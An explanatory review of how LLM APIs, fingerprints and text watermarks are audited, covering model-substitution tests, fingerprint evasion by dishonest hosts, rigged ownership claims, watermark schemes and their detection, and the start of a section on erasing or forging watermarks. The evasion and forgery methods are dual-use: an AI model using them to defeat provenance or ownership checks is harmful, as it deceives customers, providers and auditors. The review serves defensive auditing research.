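### A fingerprint made of obscure facts

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its audit on facts near the limit of what a model has learned. Most models agree on the boiling point of water, and if a fact is too obscure, even the same model may give a different answer each time. The audit uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers consistently, rightly or wrongly, while other models often disagree. In tests on four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers only 44% to 79% of the time.

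The auditor first has the official model propose obscure facts with numerical answers, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the release years of programming languages. The auditor then repeats each question with different settings and keeps it only if the answers agree. Usually, the auditor also puts the questions to a cheap model and drops any that both models answer the same way.

Next, the auditor sends the questions to the official API once more, to find out how often it disagrees with its own earlier answers. The test uses the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible at 99% confidence, $p_0$. Finally, the auditor sends the questions to the suspect API. If $k$ of its $n$ usable answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is

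$$\Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions. The official API's own answers differed between runs on 1.3% of them, or about three, which gives a $p_0$ of about 4.4%. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur about 4% of the time, so 16 is the lowest number that is significant at the 5% level. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" gave different answers to 43.8% of the questions, or about 98.

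In the main experiment, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, or in another 28 with new questions in September 2026. However, 44 tests without a false alarm can't rule out a true false-positive rate of 6%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but the auditor sends up to ten questions in one request, so a single problem could affect several answers.

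Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with other methods under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. One of these methods, IRIS, looks for patterns in a model's supposedly random choices.

| Test | False alarms in 30 honest cases | Substitutions caught out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

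Model Equality Testing caught every substitution only because it flagged nearly everything. The comparison calls for some caution, since KBF's inventors ran it and had to adapt the other methods. They had to choose a new threshold for ZeroPrint, for example, which was designed to recognise derivatives. But the result for Model Equality Testing fits what Wang and colleagues found with system prompts. The result for LLMmap makes the 11 failures among the shadow APIs less convincing, because an honest reseller that had added a system prompt might have failed too.

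An audit is cheap once the auditor has prepared the questions. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the September tests, cost about $0.67 per audit. The questions look fairly ordinary, and the auditor can replace them, which makes it harder for a host to recognise them and send them to the genuine model. A host could also try to imitate the expected fingerprint, a risk that *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines.

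KBF is less sensitive when a reseller uses a substitute model for only some requests. In simulations based on stored answers, two rounds of questions detected 95% of cases once a budget model handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. If the substitute was of a similar class to the advertised model, it had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected at the same rate.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a simpler fingerprint, the number of tokens that an API counts in a prompt. It worked perfectly on the cases used to develop the test, but on held-out cases it was usable only half the time, and it then recognised only half of the related pairs. Matching counts show that two services split and package prompts in the same way, which can happen even when the models are different. The paper recommends fixing the threshold before looking at the final test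 cases.

Fang and colleagues also used KBF on 11 real resellers. It flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and 10 of those 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. Seven resellers offered Opus at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at one. This would be expected if some resellers were substituting models to save money, though Fang and colleagues say finding the cause would require independent evidence.

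A flag can also mean that the official model has changed. In a retest after nearly six months, 10 of 11 official endpoints still matched their original answers. But GLM-5's disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so an auditor still using those answers would probably have accused an honest reseller.

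## What happens when the host or the accuser cheats?

A host that runs a stolen model controls the model's weights, the questions that reach it and the answers that leave it, while the verifier sees only the answers. The accuser's advantage is that it usually picks the questions and decides what counts as a match. Most researchers who design fingerprints and model watermarks have checked that their methods survive ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or a new system prompt, but fewer have checked what happens when someone tries to defeat or rig the test.

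### A host that tries to evade the test

Nasery and colleagues tested ten recent schemes for language models against the dishonest host, which has the weights and knows everything about a scheme except the owner's secret choices. They measured the share of the owner's test queries that stopped giving proof and, because the host also has to keep its customers, how the model's scores on four benchmarks changed.

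The schemes had four weaknesses between them. Seven relied on exact matching, in which the verifier accepts only a preset text as the model's output, so a small change to the answer makes the check fail. Many of the marked models were overconfident, giving the preset text a much higher probability than ordinary text gets, and a host can see those probabilities. Some schemes used unnatural queries, which look nothing like what customers write. In others, a statistical pattern meant for the answers to secret questions also appeared in ordinary answers, where a host could study it.

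The host evaded 100% of the test queries for eight schemes, 94% for one and 65% for another. This reduced the model's usefulness by about 10% at most, and often by 5% or less. A host that paid nothing to develop the model would probably accept that loss.

The two lower figures are better for owners than they look. EditMF, the scheme with 94% evasion, teaches the model invented facts, such as the name of the main character in a nonexistent novel. If an owner planted 16 of these, about one would survive, and an unrelated model would have little chance of guessing it.

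The scheme with 65% evasion makes the model favour a secret set of words when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. After the attack, 35 of 100 questions would still give a p-value below 0.01, whereas an unmarked model should produce about one. An owner who pooled the answers would therefore have strong evidence, although the host might notice so many questions on one subject and block them.

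The experiments used chatbots with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Nasery and colleagues didn't focus on models that reason at length or use tools. They note that some tests have none of the four weaknesses. One is the rank-based uniformity test, but it was among the tests that often gave a false result of "different model" when only the system prompt had changed.

### Schemes built for a hostile host

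Nasery and colleagues recommend that test queries look like ordinary ones and that the preset answers not stand out in the model's probabilities. The check shouldn't depend on reciting memorised text. The fingerprints should be independent of one another, and a host shouldn't be able to discover them by prompting the model.

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal to work even when the host controls everything except the verifier's secrets. The mark is also meant to keep working after a first lawsuit, when the accused could pass the revealed questions and answers on to other hosts.

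With iSeal, a registration authority gives the owner a secret key, which sets up a small encoder that turns passages of text into unreadable strings. The owner trains the model to turn the strings back into the passages. In a dispute, the judge encodes a passage not used in an earlier case, sends it to the suspect API and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. The model also learns to add redundant information to its answers so the judge can correct some errors. Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal verified ownership every time on 12 models, against more than ten attacks.

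*From Bits to Beliefs* later reported much less favourable results for iSeal. On three models, its success rates were 100%, 90% and 10% before any attack, and zero on all three after merging with another model. The 10% suggests that the mark was never properly embedded in that model, but a faulty setup less easily explains the zeros. A host could also tell iSeal's queries apart from ordinary questions, because they are encoded strings.

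*From Bits to Beliefs* also introduces SIMPRINT, a scheme that uses 192 ordinary questions with two reasonable answers each. A secret key determines which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1. Together the answers encode a 64-bit identity plus 128 bits of redundancy. The owner has to change the model's answers to only about half the questions, because the model already gives the required answer to the others.

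The verifier divides the answers into 24 groups of eight and can recover the identity if

$$2e + r \le 16$$

where $e$ is the number of groups with a wrong answer and $r$ is the number with a missing or unclear one. Eight groups can therefore be wrong if none are missing. If an innocent model chose every answer at random, the chance of its answers decoding to the owner's identity would be about 2 in 10³³.

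SIMPRINT recovered the identity in every reported test on three models, including after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and prompt changes. The models' average benchmark accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. But the paper's threat model doesn't include a host that deliberately edits answers. One wrong answer spoils its whole group, so nine wrong answers out of 192, each in a different group, are enough to defeat the test. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the test would fail about 40% of the time.

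Splitting a fingerprint into separate parts limits the damage from a leak. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, an attacker learned half the fingerprint examples and trained the model to stop responding to them. The success rate for the leaked examples eventually fell to zero. The other half still worked at least 70% of the time when the owner had split the fingerprint into four parts, and at least 80% of the time with eight parts.

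A host that sells a cheap model as an expensive one wants the test to find a match. According to *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, such a host can adjust a weak model to pass as a stronger one in current fingerprint tests, because customers can afford only a limited number of queries. A match is therefore weaker evidence if the host could have predicted the kind of questions the test would use.

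### An accuser who rigs the test

Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who wants to claim an innocent rival's model. In their version of the trial, the claim contains a set of triggers, their preset labels and a cryptographic commitment to both. The commitment also covers the accuser's identity and source model, and it has a trusted time stamp. The judge checks that the evidence matches the commitment and that the commitment is older than any made by the suspect. The judge then runs the triggers on both models and calculates each model's match rate:

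$$\text{match rate}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i) \ne y_i\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of triggers, $F(x_i)$ is the model's label for trigger $x_i$, $y_i$ is the preset label, and $f(x_i)$ is the correct label. The bracket is 1 if the model gives the preset label and that label is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The claim succeeds if both models' match rates are above a threshold.

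An accuser who doesn't have to commit to a key in advance can cheat easily. *MeMark* (2026) tested this on a spiking neural network, a type of network whose units communicate in pulses. A claimant who could inspect the model, but not change it, chose a key that fitted the model's existing preferences and matched all 32 bits of the output mark. SIMPRINT's error correction doesn't prevent this, because someone who chose the key after seeing a model's answers could make them decode to any identity. Even with commitments, an accuser could register many keys and later reveal only the one that happened to match, so a judge needs to know how many were registered.

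A time stamp proves when the accuser chose the triggers, but not how. Liu and colleagues describe an accuser who commits to the triggers before the rival's model exists. The triggers are transferable adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make many different classifiers give the same wrong answer. The accuser needs to know only what sort of data the rival model's developer will use.

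In the earlier calculation, 40 matches out of 100 were overwhelming evidence of copying. That calculation relied on an innocent model having a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, which is no longer true if the accuser has found pictures that innocent models tend to mislabel in the expected way. If 94% of innocent models would mislabel each picture that way, an innocent model should produce about 94 matches out of 100.

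### Where the judge sets the threshold

Liu and colleagues considered three ways to set the threshold. In the first, the judge trains unrelated models and uses their highest match rate, which makes it hard for thieves to escape but easy to accuse the innocent. In the second, the judge makes copies of a source model and uses their lowest match rate. This threshold is usually much higher, so it protects innocent developers but lets a thief escape by weakening the mark a little. The third is a compromise, with the threshold halfway between the other two.

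The researchers surveyed 16 schemes for image classifiers and ran experiments on six. The table gives the results for five of those six on CIFAR-10, where the innocent model differed from the accuser's in both design and training data.

| Type of trigger | Threshold from unrelated models | Halfway threshold | Threshold from copies | Innocent model's match rate on rigged triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
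| Abstract pictures | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94.3% |
| Entangled triggers | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64% | 69.3% |
| Triggers disguised as ordinary pictures | 23% | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Wrong answers from DAWN | 1% | 38.5% | 76% | 69.3% |
| Pictures meant to fool only copies | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |

The false claims beat the halfway threshold for every scheme, here and on ImageNet. They fell short of the threshold set from copies only for the disguised triggers, and for DAWN in the CIFAR-10 setting shown above. The sixth scheme tests whether a suspect model was trained on the accuser's data. It was unreliable on CIFAR-10 even with an honest accuser, because an unrelated model could score higher than a real copy.

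Liu and colleagues also made a false ownership claim against the model behind Amazon's face analysis service, Rekognition, using only its API. The model matched 68% of the rigged triggers for the five schemes in the table, above the highest threshold for any of them, 59%. Some of these thresholds mean little, though. For example, real copies matched only 2% of the honest entangled triggers for this task, so that test wouldn't have worked for an honest owner either.

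The accuser's own model can be less accurate than the rival's. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat the halfway thresholds and claim one with 86.3% accuracy. But the accuser needs data similar to the rival's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim.

### Taking the choice away from the accuser

One solution is for the judge to choose the triggers. For a watermark like Adi and colleagues', the judge would have to give them to the owner before the model's release, even though most owners will never bring a case. For a fingerprint, the judge can wait until there is a dispute, because the model doesn't need to be trained on them. Neither option works for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

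The judge can also check the accuser's triggers by running them on several unrelated models. If the test flags all of those models as stolen, the triggers are unreliable. An accuser who learned how the judge's models behave could design triggers that don't flag them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or making claims expensive.

Developers can try to protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial pictures. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, this cut the match rate on rigged triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the halfway threshold of 29% for abstract pictures. The defense also lowered the model's accuracy by about three points, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

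In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. An accuser can register pictures that nearly every good model classifies correctly with high confidence. In one test on pictures of dogs, this reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real derivatives were 0.108 away on average, so the unrelated models looked more like copies than the real derivatives did.

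With FIT-Print, the owner has to register a target in advance, such as a logo made of 256 black or white squares. The owner then alters a set of test pictures until the source model's outputs reproduce the logo. A suspect model counts as a derivative if it gets no more than 80 squares wrong. If an innocent model's squares were coin flips, the chance of this would be

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} < 10^{-9}$$

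FIT-Print recognised every derivative in the main tests and raised no false alarms in 144 tests of independent models. The formula alone shouldn't reassure a judge, because it relies on the same sort of assumption that the accuser exploited in Liu and colleagues' work. It is more reassuring that Shao, Zhu and colleagues tried to rig their own test by also tuning the pictures on unrelated models, and this hardly helped. But these tests used only four source models, all image classifiers, and FIT-Print's standard version needs the suspect model's output scores as well as its labels.

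Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, leave the accuser almost nothing to adjust. The owner picks a secret seed $K$ and applies a hash function $F$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The results are $L$ trigger pictures that look like random noise:

$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i)$$

The preset labels come from the owner's digital signature. An accuser who altered a trigger to fool more models would break the chain, so the only way to cheat is to try many seeds. The chain also lets an owner go to court more than once, because the owner reveals $B_1$ first and nobody can work out $B_2$ from it.

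The judge still needs a sensible threshold. An innocent classifier may favour some of the preset labels when given random noise, so ChainMarks measures how often the suspect model assigns each label to random inputs and calculates the threshold from that. The threshold also has to allow for an accuser who tries many seeds. If a seed has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a false match, an accuser who can try a billion seeds on similar models should expect to find about one that works.

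### Strict or lenient matching?

Some protections against a dishonest accuser make cheating easier for a dishonest host. ChainMarks' noise pictures are hard for an accuser to rig, but they are also the kind of unnatural query that Nasery and colleagues advise against.

How easily a host can evade the test depends partly on the matching rule. A verifier can require a language model's answer to begin with the preset text, accept the text anywhere in the answer, or look only for a keyword. For one of the schemes that Nasery and colleagues tested, the simplest evasion always worked against the strictest rule. Against the keyword rule, it worked about 50% of the time on one model and almost 70% on another. The host could still reach 100%, but only by interfering more with the model's answers.

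The more lenient rule also makes false matches more likely. An unrelated model is extremely unlikely to start its answer with four preset tokens. But if every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 is equally likely, the chance that a single preset token appears somewhere in a 24-token answer is about 1 in 1,300. The chance can be much higher in practice because some preset answers are common words, such as "Every" in Nasery and colleagues' tests.

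Liu and colleagues' thresholds involve the same trade-off. For the disguised triggers on CIFAR-10, a threshold of 100% protected the innocent model, but a thief could avoid detection if the copy changed just one of the 100 preset answers. At 61.5%, a thief would have to remove far more of the mark, but the innocent model would be wrongly identified as a copy.

A verifier can reduce the conflict by judging each answer leniently but the total strictly, as SIMPRINT does. This protects innocent developers only if the accuser couldn't choose questions and labels to fit other people's models, so someone else needs to choose them or check how they were chosen. iSeal comes closest to guarding against cheating by both the host and the accuser, because the authority chooses its key and passages, but its poor results after merging make it hard to rely on.

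Strict tests can also lead to false accusations when nobody is cheating. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell AI coding agents, where providers may legitimately change the system prompt or switch off the model's reasoning. It tested six existing audits on an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B in nine acceptable configurations. All six audits wrongly rejected the service in at least one configuration, and three rejected it every time reasoning was off. KBF, which had no false alarms in its inventors' tests, wrongly rejected the service 67.5% of the time in one of the model's standard reasoning modes.

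Lu, Yang and colleagues used part of their own test to compare services with a single reference configuration. When they quadrupled the number of tasks, the average false alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. A larger sample makes a difference easier to detect, even one caused only by a new setting.

Widening the tolerance didn't solve the problem, because some honest configurations differed more from the default than altered versions of the model did. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration missed all three altered versions and caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

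CertClaim instead tests the genuine model in every configuration the provider may use. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration fits all the evidence, so a substitute can't pass by resembling different configurations in different parts of the test. Across eight claimed models, the average AUC was above 0.99 and the false alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit in every setting. The auditor needs a list of permitted configurations and a trusted way to run the genuine model in each. The list must also be reasonably short, because each added configuration gives a substitute another one to match.

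## What access is needed to embed and detect an output watermark?

Most watermark detectors need only the text and a secret key, so someone with the key can check a suspicious essay without any access to the model. Adding the watermark takes more access, because the best-known schemes change how the model picks each token.

### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model produces each token, the server takes four steps:

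1. It puts the previous token through a hash function, usually together with a secret key. The result looks random but is always the same for the same token and key.
2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples a token as usual.

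Suppose the model gives "starts" and "begins" a probability of 50% each, and only "starts" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "starts" rises to 88%. After "Barack", however, the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The scheme has the most effect where several tokens are likely. A simpler version bans red tokens, which could stop the model from writing "Obama".

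To check a text, the detector cuts it into the same tokens, works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It then calculates

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens it checks and $G$ is the number that are green. Someone writing without the key should use about $\gamma T$ green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. For example, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens if half the vocabulary is green each time. If the detector finds 130, then

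$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{30}{7.07} \approx 4.2$$

About 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tested the scheme on a small open model, OPT-1.3B, by having it continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the marked texts had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. With δ = 1 it caught only 76.7%. Raising δ makes the mark stronger but distorts the text more. The detector flagged none of the human-written texts, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

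Most of the texts the detector missed were predictable. In one, which scored −1.13, the model had reproduced a real article almost word for word. Another, a sports report full of dates and times, scored 2.40. Repetition can cause the opposite mistake, where the detector flags human text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one random assignment. The detector should therefore count each pair of tokens only once.

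The detector doesn't need the model, its API or the prompt. It can also check an extract, because each green list depends only on the previous token. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a general version in which the list depends on the previous $h$ tokens. A larger $h$ makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out, but editing a single word changes more of them.

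Adding the mark requires control of the logits at every step. Logit bias, where an API still offers it, is a poor substitute. The green list changes with every token, so a customer would have to request one token at a time with a new set of biases. The list may also contain half the vocabulary, far more tokens than OpenAI's old limit allowed.

### Marking text without changing the odds

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed leaving the probabilities alone and replacing the random draw that follows, according to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each possible next token $i$. If the model gives that token a probability of $p_i$, the server picks the token with the largest value of

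$$u_i^{1/p_i}$$

If the numbers are truly random, each token is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$. A detector with the key can later find that the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers.

Researchers call a scheme like this distortion-free, meaning that any given text is as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over all possible keys. But a provider normally reuses one key, and the outputs together can then look unusual. With Aaronson's scheme, for example, the same prompt always gets the same answer under a given key.

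Google's SynthID-Text also changes how each token is sampled. It holds a knockout tournament among candidate tokens sampled from the model's probabilities, and numbers derived from the key decide each match. A tournament can have 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion samples per token, so the server has to calculate the result from the probabilities instead. As with Aaronson's scheme, embedding the watermark is impractical for a customer who receives only text.

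### A watermark that an API customer can add

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a scheme for such a customer, such as a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The customer asks the API for several continuations of the same text, uses a secret key to choose one, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

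To score a continuation, the customer's software breaks it into overlapping groups of four tokens and uses the key to turn each group into a number between 0 and 1. It adds up the numbers and converts the total into a percentile, $u$, so that longer continuations have no advantage. If the continuation appeared $c$ times among $m$ samples, its final score is

$$u^{m/c}$$

Suppose four requests return "starts at noon" twice, "begins at noon" once and "is at noon" once, with percentiles of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30. The scores are 0.60² = 0.36, 0.80⁴ = 0.41 and 0.30⁴ = 0.01, so the customer uses "begins at noon". Across many keys, "starts at noon" would have the highest score half the time, matching its share of the samples. To check a text later, the customer calculates the same numbers and tests whether their total is unusually high.

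Bahri and Wieting prove that the scheme is distortion-free if the numbers for different groups are independent. Real text partly breaks this assumption because phrases recur and the key stays the same, so they also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to the model. It helps to compare the result with the perplexity of the model's ordinary output, since a much lower value would also be a change.

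These are their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on texts of 25 to 250 tokens. The last column covers only false-positive rates up to 1%, and a score of 0.5 there still means random guessing.

| Method | Access needed to add the mark | Perplexity | AUC | AUC for FPR up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | — | 3.50 | — | — |
| Green list, δ = 2 | Control of logits | 3.69 | 0.970 | 0.833 |
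| Aaronson's scheme, adjusted for length | All token probabilities | 2.81 | 0.979 | 0.836 |
| Best of 2 samples, 50 tokens each | Text only | 3.79 | 0.696 | 0.507 |
| Best of 32 samples, 50 tokens each | Text only | 3.67 | 0.942 | 0.716 |
| Best of 32 samples, 10 tokens each | Text only | 3.80 | 0.982 | 0.890 |

With 32 samples of 50 tokens each, the watermark is weaker than a green-list watermark that changes perplexity by about the same amount. A 250-token answer also takes five rounds of 32 requests, so the customer pays for 8,000 output tokens to use 250.

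Shorter samples give the customer more chances to choose, and the mark becomes easier to detect than the green-list watermark. The number of output tokens stays the same, but the customer now needs 800 requests and must send the prompt with each one. The API must also let the customer limit the length of an answer and continue from a partly written one. Quality may suffer slightly. When Gemini compared marked answers with the model's most predictable unmarked ones, it chose the marked answer 43.0% of the time, against 47.9% for the green list. So a customer with text-only access can add a strong watermark, but at many times the cost.

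Bahri and Wieting suggest a cheaper version, in which the customer buys one answer and has a small model paraphrase it several times. The paraphrases may share so many phrases that using the key to select among them makes little difference. Several companies can also watermark the same text. A reseller that buys watermarked answers from a provider can add a second watermark and check for it without knowing the provider's key.

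### Who can check for the mark?

A provider can keep its detector private, let others use it through an API, or publish it. Swipe Insight's *Google Releases SynthID Text for Watermarking AI-Generated Content* lists all three options for SynthID-Text.

If only the key holder can run the detector, outsiders have little chance to study the mark, but they also have to trust what the key holder tells them. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court or an online platform can't check the provider's answer. A provider might, for instance, deny that its model wrote a defamatory article.

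A detection service lets a teacher or journalist submit a text without seeing the key. The provider can limit access and watch for people who submit many slightly different versions of one text, a tactic that Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn could help an attacker. Users still depend on the provider's honesty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that limiting access to selected institutions requires costly infrastructure and raises questions of fairness.

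People can use a public detector without trusting the provider or sending it private documents. But publishing the detector for an ordinary green list means publishing the key, which makes the watermark much easier to remove or forge. Some newer designs try to avoid this. One puts a digital signature in the text, which anyone can verify but only the provider can produce. Another keeps the key secret and has the provider supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the detector correctly. Wang, Ren and colleagues object that each of these detectors works only with watermarks designed for it.

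TTP-Detect, a method published in March 2026, lets an independent auditor check a text for a watermark without the key. The provider gives the auditor a version of its API that can turn the watermark on and off. The auditor first collects thousands of pairs of marked and unmarked texts and trains a small language model to tell them apart. To check a document, the auditor sends its first 50 tokens to the API as a prompt and requests 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. The auditor then uses four statistical measures to judge which set the document resembles more.

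This worked well for the green-list scheme, with AUCs of 0.993 to 0.999 across two models and two collections of text. For SynthID-Text, which changes the text less, the AUCs were 0.896 to 0.957 and the false-positive rates were 7% to 21.5%. In the worst case, the test detected 87.5% of marked texts. If 100 of 1,000 documents were marked, an auditor with that detection rate and a 21.5% false-positive rate would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 194. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more marked texts.

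The auditor still depends on the provider, which controls what the switch does. A dishonest provider could give the auditor a different watermark from the one it gives its customers. The method seems more useful for regular inspections of a cooperative provider than for deciding who wrote a particular essay.

### Testing whether an API marks its text

A customer who wants to know whether an API watermarks its output at all can test this by sending prompts, without the watermark key or a suspicious text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that use only the text an API returns to detect three families of watermark.

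Their test for green lists relies on each list depending only on the last few tokens. They asked the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits, and collected 100 answers for each combination of ten openings and nine digits. An ordinary model may prefer one fruit, but the repeated digit shouldn't affect its choice much. If one digit makes "apples" more likely after nearly every opening, and another makes it less likely, a green list is probably responsible. They calculated a p-value by shuffling the results, much as Model Equality Testing does.

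The second family uses a fixed list of secret random numbers and starts each answer at a random place in the list, so a prompt can produce only as many different answers as there are starting places. Gloaguen and colleagues requested 1,000 answers of 50 tokens to the prompt "This is the story of". An unmarked model should give 1,000 different answers, but with 256 starting places the expected number is about 251. With 2,048 places it is about 791, a shortfall that is still easy to notice.

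The third family stops marking when a sequence of tokens has come up recently, to distort the text less. The server therefore has to store recent sequences, which can reveal the watermark. The researchers asked the model to choose between two fruits, first when the sequence had come up recently and then after the server should have cleared its stored sequences. A clear difference between the two sets of choices suggests that the watermark was active in only one of them.

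At GPT-4o's prices at the time, the three tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively. On seven open models, they nearly always identified the right watermark family and rarely gave false positives. The main exception was Qwen2-7B, where the green-list test typically missed two of the eight versions tried.

They also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, for Claude 3 on the third test. A provider could still have used a different kind of watermark, but the results fit what companies were saying publicly.

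SynthID-Text came out after the first version of their study. Although it works differently from a green list, the green-list test reliably detected it in the open model Gemma-7B. They then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through its API and found no watermark, which agreed with Google's statement that it watermarked text only on Gemini's website and app.

### Who marks text in late 2026?

Those results are now out of date. As late as October 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues knew of only one deployment, on Gemini's website and mobile app. OpenAI had not adopted Aaronson's proposal. The researchers thought competition was part of the reason, because users who disliked watermarks could switch to a provider that didn't use them. The main change since then is a European Union rule that took effect in August 2026.

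| Provider | Method | Website and apps | API | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, since 2024 | Marked | No public detector for text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Marked for supported models | Selected users, such as researchers and news organisations |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | Off unless the customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

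The table mostly follows ASCII.jp's late-October comparison, *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026). The article reports that a Google employee confirmed on August 19 that the Gemini API also watermarks text. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 7, but only for images, video and audio.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. According to the company's support page, every model launched since August 2 does this, including when customers use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic was still adding the watermark to older models, and ASCII.jp lists Sonnet 4.6 among those without it in October. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text.

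Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Android Authority reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the mark is weaker where Claude has little choice of words, as in factual statements and much computer code. If Claude only proofreads a text, the mark is limited to the corrections.

OpenAI announced textGrain, a text watermark, on October 5. It uses the key to sort possible next tokens into groups, then makes some groups more likely and others less likely so that the changes average out. For example, two groups with equal probabilities could become 80% and 20% at one step, and 20% and 80% at another. The watermark is available to API customers worldwide on certain models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. A customer who turns it on avoids Bahri and Wieting's repeated sampling, but can't check for the watermark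 without access to OpenAI's detector.

OpenAI has also said that its detector, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, caught about 80% of 200-token passages on subjects such as psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*. It did much worse on mathematics. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* puts the detection rate for other European languages at 42% to 69%.

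Those figures are well below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for 200 tokens, even though the 2023 experiments used a far stricter threshold. The models and texts were different, so the gap doesn't show that textGrain is a worse method, but a teacher shouldn't expect a commercial detector to match the accuracy of those experiments.

As of August 13, Search Engine Journal had found no specific policy on marking text in Meta's or Microsoft's official materials. Lupa.cz notes that hundreds of open models carry no mark. Anyone who runs an open model controls the sampling and can leave out a watermark even if the developer recommends one.

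## Can someone who sees only outputs erase or forge an output watermark?

Someone who has only a marked text can often erase the watermark by rewriting the text with another model. Forging a watermark means putting it into text that the provider's model never wrote. This is usually harder, because the forger first has to learn part of the secret pattern from the provider's answers. Neither attack requires the key or the model's parameters. Researchers disagree about whether a determined attacker can always erase a watermark without making the text worse.

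### A proof that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. A strong watermark has to survive any change an attacker with realistic computing power can make without much reducing the output's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools, called oracles.

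The quality oracle scores how well an answer responds to a prompt, from 0 to 1. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to an answer, such as replacing a few words, and at least some of its changes do not lower the answer's quality. The attacker changes the marked text with the perturbation oracle, keeps the new version if it scores at least as high as the original, and otherwise discards it and tries again. Repeating these steps produces a random walk among good answers.

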